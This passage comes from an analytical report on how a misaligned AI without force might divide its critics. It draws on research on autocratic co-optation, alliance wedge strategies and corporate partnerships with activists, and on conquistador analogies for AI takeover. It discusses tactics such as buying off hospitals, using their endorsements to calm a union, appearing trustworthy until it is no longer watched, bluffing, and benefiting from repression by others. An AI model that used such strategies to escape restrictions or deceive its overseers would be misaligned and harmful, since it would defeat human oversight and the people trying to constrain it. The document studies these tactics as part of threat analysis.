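Buckles tests this on opposition parties in African non-democracies from 1990 to 2014, treating a permanent headquarters or a working telephone line and website as signs of an active membership. Leaders of the better-organised parties were about 10% less likely to accept a cabinet post. Rivals within the party made a leader more likely to accept if the party was poorly organised and less likely if it was well organised, presumably because a rival needs activists to challenge a leader who has made a deal. A headquarters is a crude measure of activism. Nobody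 records most of the offers that parties refuse, so Buckles had to use a statistical model to separate refusals from cases where the ruler made no offer.

*Party Organizations and the Dynamics of Autocratic Rule* (Kavasoglu 2022) reaches a similar conclusion with a larger sample of 316 opposition parties in 63 autocracies that held multiparty elections between 1970 and 2019. The sample includes 233 cases of co-optation. Kavasoglu counted a party as co-opted if it joined the ruler's electoral coalition, took a cabinet post, informally backed the ruler's re-election or supported most of the government's policies.

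Parties were less likely to be in this group if they had many local branches, active members and ties to bodies such as unions and churches, or if their leaders could not decide alone. Both patterns were stronger where the party's views were further from the ruling party's. Kavasoglu reasons that a party with a wide organisation can survive in opposition without the ruler's help and so will demand more for its cooperation, and that a leader who needs her colleagues' consent has less freedom to make a deal.

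On this evidence, the union should be harder to win over than the hospitals, because it has branches and members who can vote its leaders out, while a hospital board can sign a partnership by itself. An AI would therefore have most success with organisations that can mobilise few people. It might still value them, because legislators listen to hospitals for other reasons.

### Whether a post buys silence

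Lust-Okar's theory is about whether opponents protest, so the most relevant evidence is what parties do after they accept a post. Buckles recorded whether each party organised at least one demonstration, riot or strike against the government in a given year. Parties in the cabinet did so in 11 of 277 years (4.0%), and parties outside it in 76 of 1,370 (5.5%). The difference is too small to distinguish from chance. Buckles accepts that cabinet posts may not noticeably reduce protest, but states in the dissertation's abstract that they do.

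More strikingly, few of the parties without a post to lose protested. Buckles suggests that the threat of repression may have kept them quiet, or that they were receiving benefits that were less visible. If fear was the main reason, giving out posts did little more to keep parties quiet, and an AI without force could not count on the same fear.

Joining a government can do more lasting damage to a party than a few years of silence. After Zimbabwe's 2008 election, the opposition Movement for Democratic Change (MDC) entered a government of national unity with the ruling party. The MDC stopped mobilising people, its organisation lost momentum, and it then had its worst election result so far. A hospital association that spent several years as the AI's partner might similarly lose contact with other campaigners and find it hard to resume campaigning. But Zimbabwe's government had also used deadly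 force against some opposition protests, so the partnership was not the only thing that had weakened the party.

### Concessions to movements that were already divided

A ruler who rewards some opponents and not others may be exploiting an existing division. Cunningham (2011), in *Divide and Conquer or Divide and Concede*, asks why governments make concessions to some movements for self-determination and not to others. Internally divided movements received concessions much more often than united ones, and the more divided a movement was, the more likely concessions were. Concessions to united movements seemed to settle disputes better.

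When rewards and division occur together, the division may have come first. Suppose the union and the institute quarrel in public while the hospitals announce a partnership with an AI. The partnership might have caused the quarrel, or the AI might have made its offer to a group already losing patience with the others. To tell which, we would need to know when the quarrel began and what the hospitals were planning before the offer.

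Seymour, Bakke and Cunningham (2016), in *E pluribus unum, ex uno plures*, studied why ethnic political movements split over time, looking closely at Punjab in India. They found that concessions helped explain the splits, along with repression, the turn to violence and changes in what the movements demanded. A government may therefore reward one faction because a movement is already divided, and the reward may divide it further.

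Cunningham interprets concessions partly as moves in a continuing bargain. A government that faces several factions can make a small concession and see which of them are satisfied. An AI might similarly offer limited access to find out which critics would settle for it. Cunningham's results suggest that an AI seeking a lasting agreement would do better with a united opponent, which can speak for everyone. But if the AI only wanted to delay restrictions while it became more powerful, it might benefit from leaving the dispute unsettled.

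Delay would also be dangerous. Cunningham's later book, *Inside the Politics of Self-Determination*, reports that more divided groups are more likely both to receive concessions and to end up in civil war. A government can send soldiers against a faction that rejects the deal, but an AI without force could do little against workers who gave up on negotiation and began sabotaging its equipment.

### Rewards and threats between allied states

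In foreign policy, a *wedge strategy* is a state's attempt to split an opposing alliance or stop it from forming. Unlike the domestic cases, these cases resemble the AI's position in that the state has no legal authority over the governments it is trying to divide, so it cannot license or ban them.

Crawford (2011), in *Preventing Enemy Coalitions*, argues that the strategies likely to have large effects use *selective accommodation*, giving concessions or other inducements to one potential adversary to isolate another. Threats are riskier because they may frighten the allies into cooperating more closely. Crawford also expects rewards to work better when the divider asks for little, such as neutrality, and when the state receiving them is encouraged to continue what it is already doing. By this reasoning, an AI should find it easier to keep the hospitals from joining a campaign against it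 than to get them to leave one.

Rewards still often fail. In *The Power to Divide*, Crawford examines eight attempts from the two world wars, four of which succeeded. Germany kept the United States neutral between 1914 and 1916, and Britain and the United States did the same with Spain in 1940 and 1941. But the Entente powers could not keep Turkey neutral in 1914, and Britain and France could not neutralise Italy before 1940. Crawford chose the cases for comparison, so they do not give a general success rate, but they show that rewards can fail even when the aim is only to keep a state neutral.

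Izumikawa disputes the claim that rewards work better than coercion. States usually prefer rewards, Izumikawa argues, but they turn to coercion when an alliance threatens them gravely and they lack reward power, the ability to give the target what it wants. In 1953, for example, the United States decided to continue its economic embargo on China. The embargo led China to ask the Soviet Union for more help while the Soviet government was struggling to meet demand at home. This caused friction between the allies and contributed to their later split.

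Writers on wedge strategies count an embargo as coercion, but it involves no violence and is closer to what this report calls withholding access. If Izumikawa is right, the embargo worked in this case by making one ally a burden on the other. An AI might try to get a similar effect by cutting off the hospitals, so that they demanded help the union could not give. But the Sino-Soviet quarrel took years to develop, and the hospitals might be angry at the AI instead of the union.

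*Countering Chinese and Russian Alliance Wedge Strategies* (Wallsh, Taffer and Gorenburg, 2022), published by the American research organisation CNA, is the most systematic comparison of recent cases. It studies six attempts by China and Russia to weaken American alliances and adds three older cases. The table uses its classification. *Subversion* here means interfering in a country's domestic politics to harm it or change its policy.

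| Divider and target | Aim | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia and Germany, 2014–2018 | Keep Germany neutral over Ukraine | Rewards, then subversion | Failed |
| Russia and Greece, 2018–2019 | Split Greece from NATO over North Macedonia's membership | Subversion | Failed |
| Russia and Turkey, 2016–2019 | Split Turkey from its NATO allies | Rewards | Succeeded |
| China and South Korea, 2013–2017 | Stop the deployment of an American missile defence system | Rewards, then coercion | Mixed |
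| China and Australia, 2016–2021 | Weaken the alliance with the United States | Subversion, then coercion | Failed and backfired |
| China and the Philippines, 2016–2021 | Weaken the alliance with the United States | Rewards and coercion together | Mixed |
| Germany and France, 1904–1906 | Split France from Britain | Coercion | Failed and backfired |
| China and the United States, 1954–1955 | Prevent an American defence treaty with Taiwan | Coercion | Failed and backfired |
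| United States and Egypt, 1970s | Detach Egypt from the Soviet Union | Coercion, then rewards | Succeeded |

Russia's sale of arms to Turkey was the only clear success among the six recent cases. Wallsh and colleagues conclude that rewards generally work better than coercion or subversion, but the evidence for this is weaker than it appears. China and Russia began with rewards alone in three of the six cases, and in two of those they switched to harsher methods after rewards failed. Coercion also has a poor record partly because states use it on targets that rewards have already failed to persuade. A fair comparison would require cases where states chose between rewards and coercion at the start and the targets were equally receptive.

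The cases are stronger evidence of how threats backfire. In 1905 Germany challenged France's claims in Morocco to show the French that Britain would not defend them. This worked at first, and the French prime minister dismissed his foreign minister and offered talks. Germany refused and insisted on an international conference, which alarmed Britain. France won over Britain, Russia, Italy and Spain with side payments. The conference decided in France's favour, and the alliance that Germany had tried to break came out stronger.

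### What the target wants most

Wallsh and colleagues think reward power explains much of the difference between success and failure. At a CNA seminar on the report, Crawford suggested that a divider should ask whether it can outbid its adversary on the issue that matters most to the target, and whether it can deliver the reward alone and soon enough.

The United States used rewards to draw Egypt away from the Soviet Union. President Anwar Sadat wanted to recover the Sinai Peninsula, which Israel had captured in 1967. The Soviet Union could give him weapons, but only the United States could persuade Israel to withdraw. After the 1973 war, the United States arranged the withdrawal and gave Egypt generous financial aid.

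An AI's reward power would vary greatly from one critic to another. It could give the hospitals something they badly wanted, such as faster diagnoses. The union might want a guarantee that machines would not replace its members, which would conflict with the AI's offer to the hospitals. The institute might want only effective controls on the AI, which a misaligned system could not offer without giving up its own aims. The company that runs the system might also have to approve a large reward, so the AI could not always deliver it alone.

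Crawford pointed out at the same seminar that NATO's unanimity rule gives it a weakness shared by any coalition that needs every member to agree. A divider can block a decision by the whole alliance by winning over a single country, even a very weak one.

### Force in the background

Force played a part in these bargains. Cameroonian politicians who accepted a post from Biya knew he could also coerce them if they became too dangerous. In other cases, force produced the reward. Germany secured Soviet neutrality in 1939 in exchange for territory in Eastern Europe, and the United States could arrange the return of the Sinai only because Israel had taken it in a war. Egypt also turned to Washington after Israel, with American support, had defeated it in war. An AI that could not use force would have no conquered land to offer and no defeated opponent to rescue.

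Among the recent international cases, Russia's arms sales to Turkey come closest to dividing opponents without force. Wallsh and colleagues classify the approach as reward alone, although Turkey was dealing with a nuclear power across the Black Sea. The effect was also modest, because Turkey remained in NATO despite the dispute the sales caused with its allies. A similar result for an AI would be hospitals opposing one of the coalition's demands but staying in the coalition.

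The better evidence comes from countries where politicians could oppose the government without much fear of arrest. In Benin, as in postwar Italy, opponents had a legal route to power if they united. Arriola and colleagues describe how Italian governments built majorities by sharing benefits with politicians of very different views (*trasformismo*). Politicians who could get a share without winning an election had little reason to unite, and this pattern lasted about five decades. Patronage was only one cause of the division, because Italian parties also had deep ideological differences and the electoral rules rewarded small parties.

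In the African data, appointments are only weakly linked to electoral violence, which gives some support to the view that rewards can divide opponents without force. But adjusting for electoral violence does not account for the threat of force. A president who has never needed to arrest his rivals may have peaceful elections because they know that he could. The estimates also combine democracies with autocracies, so they do not show how large the effect would be where rivals fear arrest least.

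Even in peaceful democracies, presidents had advantages that an AI could not easily match. Only the president could appoint ministers, so a politician who refused an offer could not become one until the president lost power. Taxpayers, including opposition voters, paid for what ministers gave their supporters. An AI cannot tax anyone to pay for what it gives away, and hospitals that refuse its offer can often find another supplier.

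## Companies that favour some of their critics

A company can sue a critic or ask the police to clear protesters out of a shop, but it has no police of its own and cannot tax people, ban a hostile organisation or stop a march. The critics it tries to win over can usually find money and influence elsewhere. Companies that work with some of their critics and keep others at a distance are therefore the nearest real case to an AI that divides people through access alone.

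Most of the evidence concerns American environmental groups. In 1990 the Environmental Defense Fund began helping McDonald's cut its restaurants' waste, and the project eliminated 30% of it. Such arrangements later became common. The researcher Kate Odziemkowska recorded dealings between 500 large US companies and 136 environmental groups from 1988 to 2012. According to Rotman Insights Hub's *Friend or foe*, she counted more than 1,800 clashes and 357 partnerships, mostly with moderate groups that wanted to reform existing practices.

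### Critics who received nothing

When a company partners with one of its critics, groups outside the partnership may also hold back from attacking it. In *Ripple effects*, Odziemkowska and McDonnell (2024) studied 136 environmental groups and 600 US companies. Other groups mounted fewer protests, boycotts and lawsuits against a company if its partner was well connected in the movement and had reason to speak well of the company. The same was true if the partner was contentious and authentic, with a reputation for mobilising the movement's grassroots. The media and other observers also criticised such companies less.

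Simply comparing companies that have partners with those that don't could mislead, because a company may find a partner more easily when its critics are already losing interest. Odziemkowska and McDonnell therefore used differences in companies' and groups' willingness to collaborate that were unrelated to the level of conflict. If a company takes a partner for unrelated reasons, a later fall in protest is more likely to come from the partnership. The method depends on those reasons being unrelated, which nobody can fully check.

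An earlier version of the study, a chapter of Odziemkowska's (2019) dissertation, *The Allies Of Others*, gives an idea of how much conflict fell. It covers 110 groups and 179 companies from 2002 to 2012. Companies faced an average of 0.96 challenges a year in the four years before a partnership and 0.81 after it began, a fall of about 16%. Coca-Cola saw a much larger drop once it was working with Greenpeace on refrigeration, with challenges from other environmental groups falling from four a year to one every two years. The timber company Weyerhaeuser worked with two conservation groups and saw no drop.

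How much conflict a company faces after forming a partnership seems to depend heavily on the partner. Companies whose partner had challenged at least one company in the previous year faced 0.62 challenges on average, compared with 1.38 for those whose partner had challenged none. A clear difference remained after the researchers adjusted for each company's size, environmental record, media coverage and earlier conflicts. They think other activists treat a partnership as evidence about the company. The Environmental Defense Fund often works with companies, so other groups learn little from one more partnership. If Greenpeace agrees to one, they may conclude that it has learned something good about the company. Partners who testified more often before Congress, a sign of respectability, brought no clear reduction in conflict.

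This could help a misaligned AI with critics it could not otherwise influence. Lust-Okar's licensed parties keep quiet because they have something to lose, and an AI without force has no such hold over the groups it excludes. But if the safety institute agreed to work with the AI, the union might relax without receiving anything, because it knows how hard the institute is to please. The most convincing partners, though, are also the hardest to recruit. The Sierra Club and Greenpeace made the most challenges in Odziemkowska's sample, and neither was among the eleven groups with the most partnerships.

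Personal links might also spread reassurance between groups, but the evidence is thin. The earlier version looks at groups that shared a board member with a company's partner. If the company and its partner worked together without other participants, a linked group that had challenged the company once would make an estimated 0.20 fewer challenges the following year. Larger consortiums had no clear effect. But by the chapter's figures, such linked pairs make up only about 135 of nearly 132,000 yearly observations. At the average rate of conflict, 135 observations would contain less than one challenge, so finding none there proves very little.

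Companies hope for this kind of help. One executive told Mary-Hunter McDonnell that if Greenpeace threatened a company that was working with the animal rights group PETA, the company would expect PETA to call Greenpeace and vouch for it as "one of the good guys". PETA would have its own reason to call, because a scandal at the company would embarrass PETA too. Hospitals that had publicly endorsed an AI would also have a reputation to protect, and might defend the AI to the union without being asked. The experiment in *Extending Nonmarket Strategy* (Baron, Neale and Rao, 2016) was designed so that a cooperative activist's endorsement protected a company from attack, but hospitals would have no such power over a union.

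### Companies that join a boycott

McDonnell (2016), in *Radical Repertoires*, tracked activists' challenges to 300 large companies between 1993 and 2007 and examined what happened when a company joined activists in boycotting a third party. In 2000, for example, the department store chain Sears stopped selling Benetton's products after victims' rights groups objected to a Benetton campaign featuring death row inmates. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, 43 companies joined 74 such boycotts, and a company that did so faced 56% fewer challenges the following year.

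Some of that large fall may be due to timing. Companies tended to join boycotts when activists had been targeting them persistently and winning. A company that has just had an unusually bad year often has a better one next, with or without an ally. Many of these companies had also already made concessions, which may have satisfied some of their critics.

The activists also divided the companies. One campaign leader told McDonnell that his organisation sometimes approached the second-worst offender in an industry and made it choose between supporting a campaign against the worst offender and becoming the target itself. This tactic requires only a credible threat of bad publicity, without police or gifts. The union and the institute could use it on the companies that build AI, by promising to put less pressure on one of them if it supported restrictions on a rival's system.

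### Whether the critics had good reason to relax

Conflict might have fallen because the companies improved. Executives told McDonnell that a defensive move often grew into a genuine interest in the cause. Odziemkowska and Zhu argue in *Friend or Foe* that collaborating with activists affects how a company innovates, so a partnership may change the company's work as well as its image.

The earlier version of the environmental study tests this explanation by comparing two kinds of partnership. Some aimed to improve the company's own environmental performance. Others had aims outside the company, such as sponsoring education or producing research to support a policy change. If other groups relaxed because they expected a cleaner company, the first kind should have calmed them more. But a contentious partner brought a clear reduction only in the second kind, and the estimated effect of a shared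 board member was the same in both. Improvement therefore seems unlikely to explain the whole fall, although the researchers did not measure what changed inside the companies.

Another possibility is that critics learned something reassuring. A partner sees documents and processes that outsiders do not, and may discover that the company is better than its reputation. Other groups would then be right to turn their attention to worse offenders. But the partner may have seen only what the company chose to show it, or may be protecting its own reputation, and we can't distinguish these cases by counting protests.

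The distinction matters a great deal for an AI, because accurate information about a misaligned system would not be reassuring. Such a system could treat the hospitals impeccably for as long as it needed their good opinion. The hospitals would then honestly tell the union so, and the union would draw the wrong conclusion.

### Punishment from peers and donors

Partnerships can also provoke new attacks. When the environmental group Pollution Probe worked with a Canadian supermarket chain to certify its products, Greenpeace demonstrated at the chain's shops and handed out satirical leaflets. Odziemkowska found 72 cases in which one environmental group publicly criticised another. Such criticism was more common where there were few ties between radicals and moderates, and where the group under attack had cooperated with more companies in the previous year.

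Fear of such criticism seems to discourage moderates from accepting partnerships. In 1993 the leaders of six moderate environmental groups supported the North American Free Trade Agreement, which Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and the Sierra Club opposed. The split lasted until the protests against the World Trade Organization in Seattle in 1999. Few groups partnered with companies during those years, and none partnered with a company that activists had challenged in the previous year. After the split, nearly 40% of the companies that formed partnerships had recently faced a challenge. Odziemkowska does not claim that this proves causation, and there were too few partnerships during the split for a firm conclusion.

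Cunningham found that governments made more concessions to divided movements, which seems to conflict with Odziemkowska's finding that divisions discouraged partnerships with companies. But a government can make a concession without anyone accepting it, whereas a company needs a partner willing to work with it publicly. Similarly, if an AI set its critics against each other, fewer of them might be willing to work with it openly. Its best prospects would be organisations that do not depend on their peers or on donations. In Odziemkowska's data, divisions discouraged partnerships most among groups in poor financial health. Hospitals get their income elsewhere and could ignore the institute's disapproval more easily than a small charity.

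Donors can punish an activist group for a corporate partnership long after it began. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, for which the public blamed BP, activist groups that had worked with oil and gas companies lost an average of 61% of their contributions, while groups that had campaigned against the industry gained slightly. *Bad Company*, UC Davis' account of research by Elizabeth Pontikes, McDonnell and Odziemkowska, adds that activist groups then pulled back from collaborating with companies of every kind. If people discovered that an AI was misaligned, its partners might similarly desert it just when it most needed their support. Leaving would be harder for hospitals that had come to depend on the AI.

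### News publishers with and without a licence

AI companies already give some of their critics benefits that others do not get. People choose the recipients, usually for commercial or security reasons, so these cases provide little evidence about what a misaligned AI would do, but they provide some about how the recipients and the other critics respond.

Many news publishers object that AI companies copied their articles to train models without permission or payment. Since 2023, OpenAI has formed partnerships with news organisations around the world. It has also worked with bodies that support journalism, including the American Journalism Project and WAN-IFRA, an international association of news publishers. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023. OpenAI's response, *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, describes these partnerships at length, so they help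 the company answer a critic as well as obtain articles.

The publishers without such agreements have continued to pursue OpenAI in court, often together. In July 2026 the Times, the Daily News and 15 other media organisations accused OpenAI of withholding evidence and asked the court to penalise it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New York Times and other publishers ask court to penalize OpenAI* (2026). In September the Times, OpenAI and Microsoft each asked the judge to decide in their favour without a trial. A group of authors led by the Authors Guild (2026) filed a similar request on the same day. Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026) warns that a victory for the Times could upset business models across the AI industry.

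The dispute is largely about *fair use*, the rule in US copyright law that permits some copying without the owner's consent. According to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026), the Times, the Daily News, The Intercept, the Center for Investigative Reporting and Ziff Davis argued in an October 23 brief that the rule covers neither training on their articles nor retrieving them to answer users' questions. OpenAI has powerful support, including from the US government. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, reports that publishers claiming rights to 10.8 million works were still waiting for a decision in early November.

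The joint filings are only partial evidence of solidarity, because the court is handling the suits together. But OpenAI's agreements with others have not stopped the litigation, and one of them may have helped it. In January 2026, authors suing OpenAI asked for details of its $1 billion licensing deal with Disney, arguing that it could show a market in licences for AI training was feasible, according to Law360's *Authors Guild et al v. OpenAI Inc. et al*. Courts consider the market for a work when they judge fair use, so a payment to one owner can strengthen another owner's case. This differs from the exclusive contracts model, in which a payment to one buyer leaves the other worse off.

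Under that model, licence deals with some publishers would also not end the danger to OpenAI. If any one group could win alone, an AI would have to pay all of them, and a single successful lawsuit could set a precedent for the whole industry. Even an offer to everyone may not be enough. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a suit over pirated books. According to Publishers Weekly, some authors opted out, and six of them, including the journalist John Carreyrou, brought new claims against Anthropic and five other AI companies.

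It is harder to tell whether publishers with licences became gentler critics. A publisher has no reason to sue over articles it has agreed to license, so the lack of a lawsuit does not show that it has stopped objecting to other things. A better test would compare its editorials, its reporting on OpenAI and its lobbying before and after it signed. The best comparison group would be publishers that negotiated with OpenAI but could not agree terms. Nobody appears to have done this. The environmental studies do not answer the question either, because Odziemkowska counts a partnership only if the two sides work together towards a common result, which excludes donations and ordinary transactions such as a licence to use a logo.

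### Testers who protested

In 2024 OpenAI offered about 300 artists free early access to Sora, its unreleased video generator. On November 26 some of them protested by letting the public use it, as Goldman (2024) reported in *OpenAI's Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists*. They complained in an open letter that OpenAI was treating them as unpaid testers and "PR puppets". They wrote that OpenAI had to approve every video before they could share it and would screen films by only a few artists, chosen through a competition. The full letter appears in Elwes (2024), *Art in the Cage of Digital Reproduction*. Users made 217 videos in the three hours before OpenAI closed the tool.

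OpenAI rejected the accusations, according to The Decoder's *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work* (2024). It said that artists took part voluntarily and did not have to give feedback or even use Sora. It said the only requirements were to use Sora responsibly and keep details confidential during its development.

OpenAI had fiercer opponents than these artists, who wrote that they had nothing against AI as an artistic tool and that OpenAI would probably not have invited them otherwise. Access gave these fairly sympathetic people a new grievance and the means to act on it. Elwes writes that they knew they would lose access to Sora and to any later OpenAI projects by protesting. The loss may not have been great, because they could use other video generators, and their letter recommended four that were free to use and modify.

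Most of the 300 did not protest publicly. Seventeen artists or groups signed the letter by name, and an unknown number of testers signed anonymously. The rest may have been satisfied, felt bound by the confidentiality terms, or wanted to keep their access. OpenAI apparently then blocked Sora for all early users, including those who had not protested. In Cason and Mui's experiment, the leader could discourage resistance by singling out the player who resisted. A giver who cuts everyone off loses that advantage, because loyal recipients lose access too. But those recipients might blame the protesters and press them to stay quiet next time.

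The programme also gives some idea of the terms an outside researcher might face. OpenAI presented it partly as *red teaming*, in which people look for a system's faults before its release. A researcher who needs a company's permission to test a model and to publish the results may avoid questions that could displease the company, even if nobody threatens to withdraw permission. But access also lets researchers find faults that people without it could not see, so criticism may become better informed as well as less frequent. Nobody appears to have measured which effect is larger, or whether research funding from AI companies makes recipients less critical.

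OpenAI attached a much harsher condition to equity that its own employees had earned. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that departing employees could lose their equity unless they promised never to criticise the company. OpenAI then dropped the condition and said it had never taken back anyone's equity. The threat required no violence, and it was more powerful than the threat of losing a free video tool because the employees already regarded the equity as theirs. But OpenAI had written the terms into contracts, which embarrassed the company once outsiders read them. An AI that asked hospitals for a similar promise would risk the same exposure.

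### Approved users of the strongest models

Developers sometimes limit their most capable models to organisations they trust, because criminals could use such models to break into computer systems. This access is valuable, so an organisation might hesitate to criticise whoever can withdraw it. In June 2026 OpenAI confirmed that its GPT-5.6 models would go first to a limited number of organisations that the US government had vetted. According to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI did this under pressure from the government.

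There is no good evidence that approved organisations became quieter after gaining access. This kind of vetting also selects for trustworthiness, so many of the organisations that pass may never have been critics. Comparing the later public statements of applicants that narrowly passed and narrowly failed could help separate the effect of access from the effect of selection. Both groups would have wanted access and looked similarly trustworthy, so a difference between them would be easier to attribute to access.

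### When the government took the choice away

Earlier in June the US government had overridden a company's choice about who could use its models. An executive order of June 2 set up a voluntary scheme for developers to let the government examine advanced models for up to 30 days before release. HSF Kramer (2026) explains that the order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what companies may supply to foreigners, to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

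Anthropic could not check the nationality of so many users, so it switched off both models for everyone. According to Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein argued soon afterwards that the government had shown enormous power over advanced AI but had no coherent rules for using it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the government did not publish the order.

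About two weeks later, the Commerce Secretary allowed a list of "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, Tech Policy Press reports. Anthropic restored both models on July 1, according to an October 2026 Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. The Center for American Progress also considers the result licensing in practice.

For 19 days, Anthropic could not freely decide who used models it had built and owned. Customers who had done nothing wrong lost access along with everyone else. Hospitals would have to value an AI's offers of access less because they would face the same risk of losing it.

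The government also decided who would regain access first. It had given security reasons for its policy, and nothing suggests that it chose the trusted partners to divide its own critics. But a government that wanted to divide its critics could combine control over AI with police and courts. The result would be closer to Lust-Okar's licensed and excluded tiers than anything an AI could arrange alone.

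This override worked because Anthropic controlled the models and obeyed the order. If a misaligned system were running on computers that its developer did not control, an order to the developer might achieve little. The more people rely on a system, the more will object, often for good reasons, when a government withdraws it. The R Street Institute reports that one cybersecurity researcher complained that the June order hurt the people who defend computer systems, calling it "an own goal against us". A misaligned AI would benefit from such complaints even if it had done nothing to encourage them.

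The withdrawal may also have made customers less willing to depend on one system. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) describes the message to users abroad as a warning not to build their future on American AI. Customers who heeded that warning would arrange a second supplier, which would give any single AI less power over them.

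## Historical conquests and takeover scenarios

An AI that commands no police might still benefit from police commanded by others. Writers on AI risk often illustrate this with the European conquests of the early sixteenth century, in which a few hundred invaders brought down empires of millions, mostly by fighting alongside local allies.

### Three small expeditions

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (AI Impacts, 2020), AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo compares an AI takeover to historical conquests. He responds to the argument that an AI could take over only if it first became stronger than the rest of the world combined. His examples are Hernán Cortés in Mexico, Francisco Pizarro in Peru, and Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal.

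| Conqueror | Years | Own soldiers | Local allies | Epidemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cortés | 1519–1521 | About 500 on landing, about 1,000 at the end | 80,000 to 200,000 in the final assault | Smallpox, during the war |
| Pizarro | From 1532 | 168 at first | Some Inca generals, and for a time a puppet emperor | Smallpox, before he arrived |
| Afonso | 1506–1513 | Usually about 1,000 | One side or another in local conflicts | Played no part |

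Kokotajlo thinks the conquerors' weapons, armour and ships were better than their opponents', but not by enough to explain their victories. He doubts that 500 local warriors could have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them and gone home. He guesses that the conquerors were also better at strategy and diplomacy because they had more practice. The Spanish had already conquered the Canary Islands, and the Portuguese had spent a century taking ports along the African coast. By analogy, an AI might need only a moderate advantage in technology and cunning. Kokotajlo suggests imagining a conflict between two groups of people, one of which has AI advisers that somehow end up in charge.

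Kokotajlo developed the political side of this in a talk that June, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*. He called military takeover "a diplomatic process" of convincing people to obey. The newcomer does this partly by winning battles and partly by becoming a *Schelling point*, an option people choose because they expect others to choose it too. A city that resented Aztec rule could achieve little by rebelling alone. Once Cortés had won a few fights, each resentful city could expect others to join him, and every victory brought him more allies for the next battle. By Kokotajlo's account, about 98% of Cortés's army was native. Kokotajlo said that an AI takeover would probably be mostly non-military.

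Cortés divided the Aztec Empire by uniting people it had treated badly. The rulers Lust-Okar describes instead reward moderates so that they stay away from excluded groups. An AI could try either approach. It might find its first partners among groups that existing institutions had shut out, because they would have the least to lose by accepting help from an outsider.

### What the conquests can and cannot support

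Kokotajlo's critics mostly argued about disease. In the comments on the AI Impacts post, Matthew Barnett objected that smallpox and other Old World diseases did far more than cunning to destroy the American empires. Smallpox killed the Inca emperor and his heir, which set off a civil war between two surviving sons, and by one estimate it killed 60% to 90% of the population within a few years. Kokotajlo replied that an empire that had lost 90% of its people would still vastly outnumber the Spaniards, and that Afonso had won without any epidemic. Barnett answered that such losses also wreck the chain of command, leaving the survivors much weaker than an intact society of the same size, and that Afonso captured ports rather than whole civilisations. Kokotajlo briefly limited his claim to times of chaos, then withdrew the limit after reading three long histories.

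Whether disease helped divide the conquerors' opponents depends more on when it arrived than on how many people it killed. Tlaxcala, a state the Aztecs had never conquered, fought Cortés in September 1519 and then allied with him. Smallpox reached Mexico only in 1520, so although it may have decided the war, it does not explain why Tlaxcala changed sides. In Peru, disease probably did create the division that Pizarro exploited.

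Another reader quoted a military historian who thinks the technological gap was enormous. In his view, horses, steel or disciplined formations could each have given almost any Old World army an overwhelming advantage in the Americas, and no ships in the Indian Ocean could match Portuguese warships. If he is right, we can learn little from the conquests about what an AI with a small advantage could do.

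Historians also question whether the Spaniards were using their native allies or the allies were using them. Oxford University Press (2021), on its blog, rejects the story that Cortés toppled the Aztec empire with only 500 Spaniards, because it leaves out tens of thousands of Mesoamerican guides, warriors and translators. According to Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, native people saw the conquest as their own civil war, in which the Spaniards had an important but secondary role. Publishers Weekly's review of the book describes native people as pursuing their own political aims. Like Cunningham's divided movements, Tlaxcala and the Aztecs were already divided before the offer came, so Tlaxcala and the Spaniards each recruited the other for their own war.

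Such allies were also unreliable. Some cities joined Cortés and later abandoned him, while others stayed neutral or loyal to the Aztecs. Restall recounts that in Guatemala the Spaniards used two rival Maya peoples against each other for years and periodically attacked both. In Yucatan they looked for a similar rivalry but had to rely on a series of shaky local alliances, and they never controlled the whole peninsula. Manco Inca, whom the Spaniards had made a puppet emperor, turned on them and besieged Cuzco in 1536. The Spaniards probably survived only because of Andean allies, whose numbers grew from under 1,000 to more than 4,000 as two of Manco's brothers joined the Spanish side.

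The Spaniards later broke their treaties and subjugated their allies too. Tlaxcala was still treated better than its neighbours, but it was under Spanish rule. The hospitals might also stay better off than the union for many years and still lose any say in how the AI behaves.

These cases are hard to apply here mainly because the conquerors used force. Tlaxcala allied with the Spaniards after fighting them, and Cortés and Pizarro each took an emperor hostage. The conquerors' ability to win battles was much of the reason to join them. An AI that offers hospitals better diagnoses has not shown that it can protect them.

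All three conquerors also gained from bluffing that they represented a powerful state that would soon send more men, though in Cortés's case the Spanish governor had sent a force to arrest him. Kokotajlo suggests that an AI could bluff similarly by telling people that every later AI will recommend the same things, so they might as well come to terms with this one. The claim would make resistance look pointless, but only while people believed it.

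### Force that belongs to someone else

Despite these objections, the conquests show that a newcomer can win a war in which other people do most of the fighting. An AI with no force of its own might similarly benefit if a government or armed faction repressed people for its own reasons.

Suppose a government that wants weaker trade unions arrests people at union demonstrations, without the AI having asked for this. In the earlier example without police, a risk of arrest that lowered the hospitals' payoff by more than 15 would keep them from joining the protest. The arrests also make it dangerous for the union to protest alone.

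But the government decides whom to arrest, and it will arrest its own enemies. If it ignores the safety institute, the AI is no better protected from the institute than before. The government's enemies and the AI's would overlap more if the government came to depend on the AI, since a campaign to restrict the system would then threaten something the government valued. The AI would also come to depend on the government, which could demand more from it, replace it with a rival system or cut off its computers. Cortés had to worry about his allies because he depended on them too.

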